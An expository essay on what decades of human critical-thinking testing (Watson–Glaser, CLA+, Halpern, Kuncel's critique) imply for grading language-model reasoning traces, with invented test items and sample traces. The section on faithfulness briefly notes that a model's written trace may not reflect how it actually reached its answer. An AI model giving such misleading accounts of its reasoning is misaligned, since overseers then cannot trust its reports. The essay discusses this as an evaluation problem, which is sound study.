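# What decades of assessing human critical thinking imply for grading language model reasoning

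## What have educators and AI evaluators each been trying to grade?

Critical thinking is reasoned judgement about what to believe or do, though scholars still argue over the exact definition. *Assessing Critical Thinking in Higher Education* (Liu, Frankel and Roohr, 2014) cites a 2011 survey in which 95% of the chief academic officers at 433 institutions rated it among the most important skills for their students. *Watson-Glaser III Critical Thinking Appraisal User's Guide and Technical Manual* (Watson and Glaser, 2018) dates the first work on its critical thinking test to the 1920s, and employers and universities still use later versions of that test to choose between applicants.

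AI evaluators took up a similar job much later. A language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to write more of it, piece by piece. Recent models often write out long working before they answer a hard question, and a person or another program has to judge whether that working is any good. Like teachers, evaluators can't see reasoning ability directly, so they score a performance and infer the ability from it. Testing specialists call the ability they want to measure the construct, to distinguish it from the score.

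### Four kinds of critical thinking test

Most tests of critical thinking are multiple choice. In the Watson–Glaser, the test taker reads short passages and does five sorts of exercise: rating how likely an inference is to be true, spotting unstated assumptions, deciding whether a conclusion follows, weighing whether data warrant a generalisation, and judging how strong an argument is. Some passages cover neutral matter such as the weather. Others cover political or social controversies, because strong opinions get in the way of some people's thinking. An item of the "does it follow?" sort, invented here like the other samples below, might run:

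> Every member of the committee has read the report. Some people who have read the report oppose the plan. Does it follow that some members of the committee oppose the plan? (a) Yes. (b) No.

The correct answer is (b), because the opponents may all be outside the committee. A test taker who picks (b) gets the mark whether they worked that out or guessed.

The Cornell Critical Thinking Tests are also multiple choice, and they add questions about whether to believe a source. The harder of the two levels includes questions on definitions and planning experiments. The California Critical Thinking Skills Test bases its questions on short scenarios.

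In an essay test the test taker has to produce the criticism unaided. For the Ennis–Weir test, they read a letter to a newspaper editor and write a nine-paragraph assessment of its reasoning. A miniature version:

> To the editor: Two people broke an arm at the town swimming pool last summer, and nobody broke an arm at the library. The pool is plainly too dangerous to keep open. Only someone who cares nothing for children could disagree.
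>
> Write a paragraph on whether this letter gives good reasons for closing the pool.

A strong answer might point out that the writer never mentions how many people swam, and that the last sentence insults opponents without answering them. Another answer might make only one of these points, but make it well, or make a good point nobody expected. To help graders score such answers, test makers write a rubric, a guide to which features of a response earn which score.

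The Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment mixes the two formats. Butler, Dwyer and colleagues (2012), in *The Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment and real-world outcomes*, describe 25 everyday scenarios, each with an open question first and a set of fixed choices afterwards. The order lets the tester see what people come up with on their own before they see what they can recognise. For example:

> A newspaper reports that pupils who eat breakfast get better marks. A head teacher wants to spend the sports budget on free breakfasts.
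>
> Part 1: Write two questions you would want answered before agreeing.
>
> Part 2: Rate how much each of these questions would help you decide. "Do pupils who eat breakfast differ in other ways from those who don't?" "Which cereal do pupils like best?"

Software scores the second part. It also prompts a human grader to mark whether the answer to the first part contains a particular idea clearly, less clearly or not at all, and then calculates the points.

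The last kind is the performance task, an open exercise modelled on work that someone might really have to do. The best-known example is the Collegiate Learning Assessment, which became CLA+ in 2013. A sample task about parks from the Council for Aid to Education (2022), the test's maker, comes with six documents, among them a hospital data report, two letters and a newspaper article. A smaller task in the same spirit:

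> Your town can afford a new bus route or better street lighting. Your folder holds a bus company's survey of 40 of its own passengers, a police table of night-time accidents, a resident's angry letter and a news story about another town's buses. Write a memo recommending one option, and explain which documents you relied on.

Two graders score each CLA+ response from 1 to 6 on each of three scales: analysis and problem solving, writing effectiveness, and writing mechanics (Council for Aid to Education, 2025). One grader may be a machine that uses an older statistical method of comparing texts, so automatic grading of written reasoning predates language models.

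The table gives the size of each test. The details come from Liu and colleagues, except for the Watson–Glaser row, which comes from the manual for the test's third edition.

| Test | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Watson–Glaser III | Multiple choice | 40 questions from a larger bank |
| Cornell, Level X (grade 5 and up) | Multiple choice | 71 questions, 50 minutes |
| Cornell, Level Z (grade 11 and up) | Multiple choice | 52 questions, 50 minutes |
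| California Critical Thinking Skills Test | Multiple choice | 34 questions, 45 minutes |
| Ennis–Weir | Essay | 40 minutes |
| Halpern, long form | Open answers, then fixed choices | 25 scenarios, usually 60–80 minutes |
| CLA+ | Performance task and multiple choice | One task and 25 questions, 90 minutes |

### Validity and reliability

An employer might take a student's high score on one of these tests as a forecast of performance at work, while the student's university takes it as proof that its courses are effective. The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint rulebook of three American professional bodies, defines validity as the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assessment* concludes from this that no test is valid or invalid in itself.

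The original Collegiate Learning Assessment shows why it matters how test scores are used. Each student took either a performance task or a writing task, assigned at random, and the test's makers used the results to estimate how much a college contributed to its students' skills. Evidence for a claim about a college would not have supported a claim about any one student. CLA+, in which every student takes both a task and the multiple-choice section, is meant to support both kinds of claim.

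Ennis (2005), in *Supplement to the Test/Manual Entitled The Ennis-Weir Critical Thinking Essay Test*, complained that this way of talking neglects what users want to know, which is whether the test works. He preferred to ask how well a test measures its target in a given situation, with standard conditions as the default. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since on either view a test that works for native English speakers may fail for people still learning the language.

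The *Standards* list five kinds of evidence for validity. The first is test content, meaning whether the questions cover the construct. The philosophers of education Stephen Norris and Ruth King built a test of how well students judge observation reports. They started with 31 principles for judging such reports, and their 50 questions cover 29 of them.

Response processes, the second kind, are what goes on in people's heads as they answer. Norris and King interviewed roughly 100 students about their choices and rewrote questions until right answers generally came from good thinking and wrong ones from poor thinking. This takes a lot of work, but it directly addresses the problem of the coin-tosser, who can answer correctly without thinking.

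Evidence from internal structure concerns whether the parts of a test relate to each other as its makers suppose. On older forms of the Watson–Glaser, scores on three of the five sections tended to rise and fall together, so the publisher now reports three subscores instead of five.

The fourth kind is relations to other variables. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 84 government analysts whose Watson–Glaser scores had correlations of .32 to .52 with supervisors' ratings of their work, after a correction for inconsistency in the ratings. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) That is decent support for using the test in hiring, but weaker support for the claim that it measures critical thinking in particular, because other abilities might explain the same correlation.

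The fifth kind is the consequences of using the scores. Watson and Glaser warn employers that tests like theirs are likely to produce adverse impact, which typically means that one group's selection rate falls below 80% of another's. If such a gap arose because the test required harder reading than the job does, the employer would be misinterpreting the scores, but the gap alone does not show this.

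All five stem from two ways a test can miss its construct. It can leave out part of the construct, or it can measure something else as well. Six of the 18 points for the CLA+ task go to vocabulary, grammar and sentence structure. The Council for Aid to Education says the test covers written communication, so these points belong in the score, but they become a problem when someone reads the total as a measure of critical thinking alone.

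Reliability is a narrower matter. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define it as the consistency of scores when someone repeats the measurement, and stress that the investigator has to decide what counts as a repeat. It usually comes in four forms:

- parallel-forms reliability, across different versions of a test;
- internal consistency, across the questions within one test;
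- test–retest reliability, across occasions for the same person;
- inter-rater reliability, across graders of the same answer.

The three marks a student gets for one memo can agree very well and still tell us almost nothing about how the student would do on the next memo. The Council for Aid to Education reports a reliability of .92 for the CLA+ performance task, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It calculated that figure, an internal-consistency estimate, from the three rubric scales applied to one piece of writing. Liu and colleagues quote a reliability of .43 for the same section, from a 2013 report by the same organisation. They don't say which form of reliability the .43 represents, so the two numbers may not be comparable.

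Low internal consistency isn't always a flaw either. If critical thinking consists of separate skills, a test that covers all of them should show some inconsistency between its questions. High reliability of any sort also doesn't guarantee that a test measures what it is meant to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard example of a bathroom scale that always shows the same wrong weight.

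### What a language model writes, and what there is to grade

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes on the way to its answer. Traces can run to many pages, and some developers show users only a summary. A short invented one will do here. The question is this: Clinic A treated 60 patients and 45 recovered, while Clinic B treated 80 patients and 64 recovered. Which clinic had the higher recovery rate? The model writes:

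1. At Clinic A, 45 patients recovered.
2. At Clinic B, 64 patients recovered.
3. Since 64 is more than 45, Clinic B had the higher recovery rate.
4. The answer is Clinic B.

The answer is right, because Clinic B's recovery rate was 80% and Clinic A's was 75%. But step 3 compares numbers of patients when the question was about rates. Comparing the numbers who did not recover, 15 at Clinic A and 16 at Clinic B, would have favoured Clinic A. If Clinic B had treated 100 patients with the same 64 recoveries, step 3 would have given the wrong answer.

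A grader who looks only at the final answer gives this trace full marks. Such grading is easy because a simple program can compare the answer with a key, but like the multiple-choice item about the committee, it doesn't check the reasoning behind the answer.

A grader can also go through the trace for step soundness, which means whether each step follows from what precedes it. Steps 1 and 2 come straight from the question and step 4 follows from step 3, so only step 3 fails. It is an easy failure to miss, because every line of the trace is true. Clinic B really did have the higher rate. A grader who asks "is this line correct?" will pass all four lines, and one who asks "does this line follow?" will stop at the third. (Some researchers call this property the validity of the trace, which invites confusion with the validity of a score.)

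A third target is the quality of the whole argument, which is the closest to what an essay grader looks for. This includes whether the argument addresses the question, uses the evidence that matters and considers other explanations. The original clinic question hardly requires any of this, but "Which clinic should a patient choose?" would, because Clinic B may have taken healthier patients. That question has no answer key, so the grader needs a rubric or considerable judgement.

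A trace is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Perhaps the model did compare 64 with 45, in which case the trace is a faithful record of bad reasoning. Or perhaps its internal computation tracked the two rates, or merely favoured the option named last, and step 3 is a plausible sentence that played no part in the answer. Nobody can tell from these four lines which happened. A similar problem led Norris and King to interview students. A trace comes with every answer and looks like evidence about response processes, but it is such evidence only to the extent that it is faithful, and researchers have found reasons to doubt that traces are.

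### Who does the grading, and what for

Human graders of model output range from specialists to crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. A specialist can spot an error in a chemistry argument that a crowd worker would miss, but specialists are scarce and expensive. Evaluators therefore use language models for much of the grading. These model graders receive the question, the response and often a rubric, and either give a score or pick the better of two responses. Human graders sometimes disagree with each other, and model graders have their own faults.

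Formal checkers are programs that verify a proof line by line against fixed rules of logic, so applying the rules requires no judgment. A checker would reject step 3 unless the model supplied the missing comparison of rates. But someone must first put the argument into a formal language, and a memo about buses and street lights is hard to formalise at all. The checker also cannot check whether the formal statement captures the question that people meant to ask.

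Evaluators use the resulting scores to compare models, often on public sets of test questions called benchmarks. Developers also use the scores to help decide whether a model is fit for release. For instance, a score on hard scientific problems may help them judge whether the model could help someone do serious harm. In that case, a score that is too low can be more dangerous than one that is too high.

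Developers also use scores in training, which makes the model more likely to produce responses like the high-scoring ones. If the score depends only on the final answer, the clinic trace receives the full reward, and training can reinforce comparing raw counts as well as answering correctly.

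## Is critical thinking one skill, several, or general ability under another name?

The people who wrote the main critical thinking tests disagreed about what they were testing. Robert Ennis, who co-wrote the Cornell and Ennis–Weir tests, defined critical thinking in 1985 as reasonable, reflective thinking "focused on deciding what to believe or do". Diane Halpern, who wrote the Halpern assessment, defined it as the use of skills or strategies that make a desirable outcome more likely. If reading both sides of every local dispute never improved anybody's decisions, the habit could count as critical thinking only under Ennis's definition.

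In 1990 a panel of 46 experts finished a two-year attempt to answer this question using the Delphi method, in which experts give opinions and reasons over several rounds until they converge. Facione (1990) reported to the American Philosophical Association in *Critical Thinking* that the panel had agreed on six core skills: interpretation, analysis, evaluation, inference, explanation and self-regulation, which means checking and correcting one's own thinking. A person doesn't have to be good at all six to count as a critical thinker. A reader of the clinic trace would need analysis to notice that step 3 uses raw counts, and evaluation to judge that raw counts can't answer a question about rates.

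Thirty years later, Facione (2020), in *Top 10 Critical Thinking FAQs*, asked whether experts can agree on a definition and answered, "Yes. And they have." Liu and colleagues compared seven frameworks from education and employment and found no clear-cut definition. Both are right in a way, because the panel agreed on a definition its own members could endorse, while other people kept using their own.

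### Being able and being willing

Someone can be good at spotting bad arguments but rarely do it. Researchers call the ability a skill and the tendency to use it a disposition. The Delphi panel described an ideal critical thinker who is inquisitive, fair-minded and willing to reconsider, but most members refused to make these traits part of the definition. Many worried that a person could have the skill and still use it unfairly. Other scholars wanted willingness in the definition because a skill does little good if it isn't used.

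If skill and disposition were closely correlated, one test would be enough to measure both. Facione and his colleagues wrote a separate test for each. The California Critical Thinking Skills Test, the multiple-choice test described earlier, measures skill. In the California Critical Thinking Disposition Inventory, respondents agree or disagree with 75 statements, such as that they would use any reason that worked to win people over.

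*The Disposition Toward Critical Thinking* (Facione, 2000) analysed data on 7,926 students from 50 American nursing programmes. The two tests correlated at .20 among the 1,557 students who took both on entry, and at .17 among the 793 who took both on exit. A correlation of .20 means that differences in one score account for about 4% of the variation in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy wrongly describes this as a result from almost 8,000 students, which is the size of the whole dataset. Smaller studies found correlations from .09, among 133 accountants, to .41, among 193 tenth-graders.

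The true correlation may be stronger than .20, because the inventory relies on self-report. People may pick the answer that looks good or misjudge their own habits, and both errors tend to weaken a correlation. Facione replies that American students do badly on the truth-seeking statements even when the flattering answer is obvious. That is decent evidence against faking, but it doesn't show that people judge their own habits accurately.

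The same distinction applies to language models. An evaluator who asks a model "Does step 3 follow?" learns whether it can find the flaw in the clinic trace. To learn whether the model looks for such flaws without a hint, the evaluator has to give it the clinic question and read what it writes.

### Do the tests measure separate skills?

If critical thinking consists of several skills, a test should be able to score them separately. The California skills test reports five subscores: analysis, evaluation, inference, deduction and induction. Liu and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Leppa that found internal consistency between .21 and .51 for these subscales. Loo and Thorpe (1999) found a range of .17 to .74 for the Watson–Glaser subscales. Facione, who developed the California test, calls tests with internal consistency below .50 suspect.

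The California test's developers reported reliabilities of .68 to .70. If those figures describe the whole test, some of the gap comes from length, because fewer questions give a less consistent score. By the standard formula, if a test has a reliability of .70, a random third of its questions would have a reliability of about .44.

As noted earlier, a test of several skills should show some inconsistency across the test as a whole. But the questions within the inference subscale are all supposed to measure inference, so scores on them should correlate.

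A 2008 meta-analysis by Bernard and colleagues pooled 60 published studies of the Watson–Glaser and found a single component, meaning roughly that one underlying dimension was enough to describe how scores on the five sections rose and fell together. The test is multiple choice, so this can't be a halo effect, in which a grader's overall impression spreads into separate scores. But the subscores are so noisy that they could hide real differences between skills, which makes the finding weaker evidence for a single skill than it looks. It is safe to conclude only that the Watson–Glaser can't distinguish the skills.

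Ku's 2009 review found that researchers with no tie to a test's authors tend to report lower quality than the authors and their affiliates do. This is a reason to discount publishers' figures, though bias may not explain the whole difference, since outsiders also test different groups of people. Liu and colleagues, who report Ku's finding, have a stake too, because their employer, ETS, sells a competing test and their review ends by proposing a new one.

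Scores on different critical thinking tests are also only moderately correlated. In one group of 198 American undergraduates, scores on the Watson–Glaser and the Ennis–Weir correlated at .37. Each test correlated slightly more strongly with the verbal section of the SAT, the American university admissions test (.43 for the Watson–Glaser and .40 for the Ennis–Weir). Those differences are too small to mean much alone, but they hint that the tests may have little in common besides general ability.

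### Kuncel's challenge

The psychologist Nathan Kuncel made the case for that suspicion in *Measurement and Meaning of Critical Thinking* (2011). He pooled five studies with 1,507 people and found an average correlation of .41 between different critical thinking tests. Their average correlation with tests of general ability, such as the SAT, was .48. For comparison, the SAT's reading and writing tests correlate at .71.

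Unreliable tests can't correlate very highly. Two tests that measured exactly the same thing, each with a reliability of .70, would correlate at only about .70. The observed correlation of .41 is well below even that. Kuncel accepts that test makers with different definitions may have built different tests on purpose, but he calls this a sign of an immature field.

He accepts that the tests predict grades and job performance. Their average correlation was .27 with grades in higher education and .32 with supervisors' ratings at work, although the second figure comes from three studies of the Watson–Glaser with 293 people. But he objects that ability tests predict the same outcomes about as well. To count as a separate construct, critical thinking should improve the prediction when we already know people's ability scores.

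Kuncel's averages allow a rough estimate of how much a critical thinking test adds to the SAT in predicting first-year grades. The SAT alone correlates .35 with grades. Adding a critical thinking test that correlates .27 with grades and .48 with the SAT would raise the combined correlation only slightly, to about .37. This calculation is only an illustration, because it mixes figures from different groups of students.

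Evidence from ordinary life might support the tests better, and such evidence is almost a requirement under Halpern's definition. In a 2012 study, Heather Butler compared 131 people's scores on the Halpern assessment with their reports of negative life events. Higher scorers reported fewer such events, with a correlation of −.38. Butler didn't control for general ability, and Liu and colleagues note that other abilities could therefore explain the result.

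In an earlier study, Halpern found a correlation of .58 between her test and the SAT's verbal section. For ability, as that section measures it, to account for all of Butler's result, it would have to correlate at about −.66 with negative life events, which is twice the size of anything Kuncel found for grades or job ratings. If that correlation were a more ordinary −.30, critical thinking would still correlate at about −.27 with life events after controlling for ability. So some of Butler's result would probably remain, although a better measure of ability might remove more of it.

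Kuncel himself supplies several other replies for people who defend critical thinking as a separate construct. Skill at algebra correlates very strongly with skill at calculus, but a job that needs calculus still needs someone who knows calculus. Nursing students with high SAT scores tend to know more about nursing, but no hospital would let people treat patients based on their SAT scores.

If a course raised students' critical thinking scores but not their general ability scores, the tests would be measuring different things, even if the scores were closely correlated before and after the course. Kuncel found that instruction does raise scores on particular critical thinking tests. But he warns that many courses teach material specific to the test, so the gains from those courses may not extend beyond it.

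The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the same kind of correlation. Facione reports a correlation of .72 between the California skills test and the GRE, an American exam for graduate school, and counts it in the test's favour. The GRE's verbal and analytical sections require reasoning, so scores on a reasoning test should correlate with scores on those sections. On Kuncel's approach, a correlation that high suggests the California test adds little to the GRE. Neither interpretation means much unless someone specifies in advance how high the correlation should be.

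Kuncel defines critical thinking more narrowly, as a limited set of specific, teachable skills such as telling correlation from causation. This is close to John McPeck's argument that good thinking is specific to its subject. The test evidence fits Kuncel's view better than the view that critical thinking consists of six measurable skills. A total score gives some indication of how well a person reasons, but an ability test would give much of the same information. The subscores are too unreliable to show which skill a person lacks.

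### Two definitions of reasoning quality in AI

AI researchers have also built rival definitions into their scoring methods. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) starts from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how arguments work. In Toulmin's terms, "Clinic B had the higher recovery rate" is a claim, and the patient numbers are data. A warrant connects the two, for instance the principle that the clinic where a larger share of patients recovered has the higher rate. Backing supports the warrant, perhaps with a definition of "rate". A qualifier, such as "probably", expresses how certain the speaker is, and a rebuttal raises an exception, such as the possibility that Clinic B took healthier patients.

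Kim and Yang add two labels from the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people keep track of their own thinking. Monitoring covers remarks like "wait, let me check that", and evaluation covers judgements that a result is right or wrong.

A program splits the trace into sentences, and a small language model gives each sentence any of the eight labels that apply. Fixed rules then produce two numbers:

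- **The sentence score, V**, is an average over all sentences. A sentence gets 1 if its labels match an approved combination, such as data alone or data with a warrant. A hedged claim gets 0.5, and a sentence that only monitors gets 0.
- **The transition score, C**, depends on which labels follow which in neighbouring sentences. Data followed by a claim is a good transition, monitoring followed by a qualifier is a bad one, and many others are neutral. C = ½ × (1 + (good − bad) / all transitions).

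The final score, 0.7V + 0.3C, doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true or whether a warrant supports its claim. The labels are also imperfect. The small model averaged an F1 of .67 against three human researchers' labels on 400 sentences. F1 penalises both missed and false labels and has a maximum of 1. The model did worst on warrants, at .55, and the clinic trace's error is in its warrant.

Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, divide quality into six dimensions instead:

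- correctness, the share of right final answers;
- consistency, how often three runs on a question produce the same answer;
- robustness, how often a right answer survives a rewording of the question;
- local logical coherence, how rarely a sentence contradicts the one before it;
- efficiency, which rewards right answers in fewer words;
- stability, how similar the traces stay from run to run.

Şenol and colleagues scored seven models on 975 questions from four test sets. Their four measures, correctness, consistency, robustness and efficiency, overlapped much as the California subscales do, with correlations of .57 to .93. Some of this overlap comes from how the measures are defined, because robustness counts only questions the model first got right, and the formula for efficiency includes correctness. When the researchers held correctness constant, the correlation between consistency and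 efficiency dropped from .87 to .15. The apparent number of dimensions also depended on the scoring software. An earlier version treated two differently worded answers as inconsistent even if both gave the same number, and the four measures looked more separate until the researchers fixed this.

Only coherence was clearly distinct, with a correlation of −.08 with correctness. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, scored highest of the seven models on coherence and lowest on correctness. This may mean that coherence adds information, as Şenol and colleagues conclude, but random numbers would also be unrelated to correctness, and a one-sentence answer automatically gets full marks for coherence. The correlation estimate comes from just 28 pairings of a model with a test set, and its margin of error runs from −.44 to .29.

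### The clinic question under two definitions

Call the model that compared raw counts in the clinic trace Model 1. Now suppose Model 2 answers the same question like this:

1. Wait, the clinics treated different numbers of patients, so I need to compare rates.
2. Clinic A's rate was 45 out of 60, or 75%.
3. Let me check Clinic B the same way.
4. Clinic B's rate was 64 out of 80, or 80%.
5. So the answer is probably Clinic B.

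Most teachers would prefer Model 2's answer. The labels behind the TRACE scores in the table were assigned by hand, following Kim and Yang's published examples.

| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Right | Right |
| Steps that follow | 3 of 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Neighbouring sentences free of contradiction | All | All |
| TRACE score | .94 | .59 |
| Final answer if Clinic B had treated 100 patients | Wrong | Right |

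Step soundness ranks Model 2 first, while TRACE ranks Model 1 first. Both models score .8 on transitions, so the whole difference comes from the sentence scores. Model 1 gets a perfect 1 because each of its sentences looks like a proper part of an argument. Model 2 gets 0.5 because it receives no marks for sentence 1, which is the most important thing either model wrote, or for sentence 3, and it loses half the marks for "probably".

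The last row of the table is worse news for TRACE, because Model 1's four lines would still score .94 with the wrong answer.

Real models can also rank differently on accuracy and TRACE score. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, DeepSeek-R1 got 92% right and GPT-OSS-20B got 65%, but GPT-OSS-20B had the higher average TRACE score, .623 to .581. Style may be part of the reason. Across all the test sets, DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged 124 sentences and GPT-OSS-20B's averaged 55, and a longer trace has more room for reconsidering earlier steps.

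### Can answer accuracy validate a reasoning score?

Kim and Yang's main evidence for TRACE is its correlation with accuracy. They collected 26,320 traces from seven models on 39 test sets. Across the 273 model-test set pairs, average TRACE score had a correlation of .74 with accuracy. The correlations for trace length and vocabulary variety were far lower.

Some of this correlation comes from how Kim and Yang built the score. To decide which transitions were good or bad, they tried many arrangements and, among those that fitted the theory, kept the one that correlated most highly with accuracy.

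Question difficulty could produce much of the rest. Models presumably hesitate less on easy questions and get more of them right, so a score that penalises hesitation will rise with accuracy even if it detects no bad reasoning. This would fit the correlations of .78 to .91 across test sets for each single model. Someone choosing between models needs to know how they compare on the same questions, and there the correlation is less consistent. Across the seven models, Kim and Yang's published averages give a correlation of about .92 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only about .32 on the AIME problems. With seven models, neither figure is precise.

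People also want a reasoning score to distinguish traces that accuracy can't, such as the two answers to the original clinic question. Even with better data, a correlation with accuracy would be no evidence about those cases. If the correlation were perfect, the score would be redundant wherever an answer key exists. Kim and Yang's own examples show that the score and accuracy can diverge: a chemistry trace with a false premise and a wrong answer scored .86, while a hesitant trace with a correct psychiatric diagnosis scored .42. They state that TRACE measures structure, not factual correctness.

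Accuracy is still relevant, because over many questions sound reasoning should lead to more right answers, so a strongly negative correlation would have been a bad sign. TRACE also helped in training. When Kim and Yang rewarded a small model for accuracy and length, it reached 77.9% on a set of school mathematics problems, and when they added TRACE to the reward, it reached 84.7%. This is good evidence for using TRACE as a training signal, but much weaker evidence that a TRACE score measures whether the steps follow.

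To test that interpretation, researchers could have people mark each unsound step and compare the scores with their judgements. They could also use pairs of questions like the two versions of the clinic problem, where the same bad step leads to a right answer in one and a wrong answer in the other. A score that measures sound reasoning should put Model 2 ahead on both versions.

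## Does good reasoning in one subject predict good reasoning in another?

People who use a reasoning score nearly always want to predict how well someone will reason about questions outside the test. An employer who gives the Watson–Glaser to applicants for a sales job, for example, hopes that those who reason well about the weather on the test will also reason well about customers.

In his 1981 book *Critical Thinking and Education*, the philosopher John McPeck argued that the idea of a general critical thinking skill is confused, because "thinking is always thinking about X" and X is always something in particular. He concluded that no such skill exists and that a separate course can't teach it. By the same logic, a general test can't measure it. On this view, someone who reasons badly about the French Revolution should learn more history.

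Paul (1985), in *McPeck's Mistakes*, applied McPeck's argument to writing. Nobody can write without writing about something, yet general writing skills exist and people teach them. He also pointed out that many questions belong to no single subject. Alcoholism can be a disease, a crime, a moral failing or a cultural pattern, and no specialist has the authority to say which. The comparison with writing seems to me to refute the claim that a general reasoning skill is impossible, but it doesn't show that one exists, or that it accounts for much of what good reasoners do.

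Robert Ennis helped to clear this up in 1989 by asking what "subject-specific" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three claims:

- **Conceptual specificity** is the claim that every thinking skill belongs to a subject by definition. It has easy counterexamples, such as noticing that someone has confused a necessary condition with a sufficient one.
- **Epistemological specificity** is the claim that standards of good reasoning vary between fields. This is partly true, since solving a differential equation is nothing like deciding whether a painting is a genuine Picasso. Ennis objected that nobody can say exactly where a field ends, and that some principles hold in many fields.
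- **Domain specificity**, which the encyclopedia calls empirical specificity, is the claim that people who reason well in one area don't necessarily reason well in another.

McPeck welcomed the clarification in his reply, *Critical Thinking and Subject Specificity* (1990). Domain specificity matters most for testing, and only data can settle how far it holds.

### Why people miss a structure they know

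The psychologist Daniel Willingham explains domain specificity without relying on McPeck's philosophy. In *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (American Educator, 2020), he accepts that some principles apply everywhere, but says that people who learn a principle in one setting often fail to notice that it applies in another.

Someone who has learned to compare rates in the clinic question might still conclude that an airline that lost 200 bags last year is more careful than one that lost 300. The two questions have the same structure, even though one is about patients and the other is about luggage.

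In a classic experiment, researchers asked people how to destroy a tumour with a ray that also damages healthy tissue. Some had just read a story about rebels who attack a fortress by sending small groups from several directions to meet at the target. The same approach works with weak rays, but these readers still couldn't solve the tumour problem. Once the researchers mentioned that the story might help, nearly 100% solved it, according to Willingham. So people could use the analogy but didn't think to.

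Practising on many versions of a problem or comparing two solved examples makes the problem's structure easier to see. But recognising the structure isn't always enough. Science students learn that the treatment and control groups should be alike in every relevant way except the treatment. To apply that rule in a study of learning, they also have to know which characteristics affect learning. This need for subject knowledge may be why neurologists don't diagnose heart cases well, although experts working just outside their field still do better than novices.

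Teaching studies mostly fit this account. *Easier Said Than Taught* (2026), a review of critical thinking in higher education, concludes that teaching within a subject promotes near transfer (using a skill in similar situations), but that far transfer (using it in unfamiliar ones) is hard to achieve. Willingham reports that evaluations of general thinking programmes seldom test for transfer, and that those that do find no benefit or a modest one that fades quickly. The results for learning to program are better. A meta-analysis found modest gains in mathematics, reasoning and creative thinking, but none in literacy.

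In 2015, Abrami and colleagues pooled experiments and quasi-experiments on teaching critical thinking. Dialogue, mentoring and work on realistic problems each made the teaching more effective, and combining all three worked best. Students taught critical thinking both in a separate course and within their subjects did better than students taught in only one of these ways, but the difference could have been due to chance. This is at most mild evidence against McPeck's view that a separate course adds nothing. Most of the studies also didn't follow students long enough to see whether the gains lasted.

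### Testing within a subject or across subjects

If reasoning depends this much on subject knowledge, perhaps universities should drop the standardised tests and have each faculty assess critical thinking in its own coursework. A history department could grade how students handle sources in the essays they already write. Scholars also still dispute what the general tests should measure, and a short multiple-choice paper leaves out most of what students do in an essay or a laboratory report. But marks from different departments would be hard to compare, because a good mark in history needn't mean the same thing as a good mark in physics.

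People who build general tests reply that problems in life aren't divided by academic subject. *Performance Assessment of Critical Thinking* describes the approach of an international group that develops tasks like those in the CLA+. The group focuses on general skills because adults face conflicting evidence and principles at work, in their families and as citizens. It also acknowledges that a more demanding level of critical thinking requires knowledge of a discipline. Davies, of the University of Melbourne, calls the choice between general and specific skills a fallacy. A university can test both, but it still needs to know how well a general score predicts reasoning in a particular subject.

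Some of the best data come from the makers of a general test, the Collegiate Learning Assessment (CLA). In *Majors Matter*, Steedle and Bradley (2012) analysed the scores of 12,632 final-year students at 236 American colleges, each of whom had taken one of six performance tasks from the original CLA. If subject knowledge mattered a lot, natural science students should have had an advantage on the task about deformed wildlife, and humanities students on the task about classifying writings and artworks.

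Students had no significant advantage on tasks that matched their field. The match accounted for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in scores, roughly what chance would produce, although humanities students did a little better than usual on the humanities task and natural scientists a little worse.

The fields did differ in their overall averages. Natural science students averaged 1,235 points and education students 1,142, a gap of about half a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread in scores, here among students at the same college). Much of the difference between fields existed before college. After adjusting for admission scores, sex, race and home language, Steedle and Bradley estimated a gap of only 0.16 standard deviations between natural science and business students.

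Steedle and Bradley found in 2012 that students' performance differed by field on average, and that the differences stayed about the same whatever the task was about. The same organisation presented a later study as confirming this result, but The EduLedger reported that study under a headline making a broader claim, that students from different fields perform no differently.

Liu, Roohr and colleagues (2021), in *Are Fourth-Year College Students Better Critical Thinkers than Their First-Year Peers?*, compared the two groups on a test from ETS. They answer "Not So Much" in their subtitle and add that college major matters. The difference between majors fits either side of the debate, because some degrees may teach general reasoning better than others, attract better reasoners, or give more practice at the kind of reasoning the test rewards.

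The 2012 study can't show whether a student who reasons well on one task also reasons well on another, because each student took only one. Two students in the same field could swap ranks from task to task without changing the field's average. Several tasks also involved three or four fields, which would make any advantage students had in their own field harder to detect.

Nagel, Zlatkin-Troitschanskaia and colleagues (2020), in *Performance Assessment of Generic and Domain-Specific Skills in Higher Education Economics*, asked 55 students at a German university to write a recommendation on whether a small town should put up wind turbines, using documents of mixed quality. Their scores correlated at .11 with an economics test, which 36 of them took, and at .35 with a short intelligence test, which 46 took. Of the 15 students who did badly on the wind turbine task, eight had done well in economics.

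Nagel and colleagues conclude that many economics students can't apply what they know. But students were told to use only the documents provided, so the task may not have called for much economics. The economics test also measured knowledge of the subject, not reasoning about it. With so few students, the two correlations may not really differ. The first could plausibly be anywhere from about −.2 to .4, and the second from about .1 to .6.

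Subject knowledge hardly matters on the general tests, yet the teaching results show that skills rarely transfer far beyond the subject in which people learned them. I think both can be true, because a performance task removes the two obstacles that Willingham describes. The folder supplies the facts, and the instructions make it obvious that the job is to weigh evidence. Outside the test, people have to find the facts and notice for themselves that an argument needs checking. A high score shows that someone can reason well with that help, but most users of the score want to know more than that.

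### Does training a model on mathematics help it elsewhere?

A language model is trained on text about nearly every subject, so missing knowledge is usually a smaller obstacle for it than for a student, but it still has to use a suitable method. Researchers can study transfer more directly in models than in people, because they can train a model on one subject and test it on others before and after.

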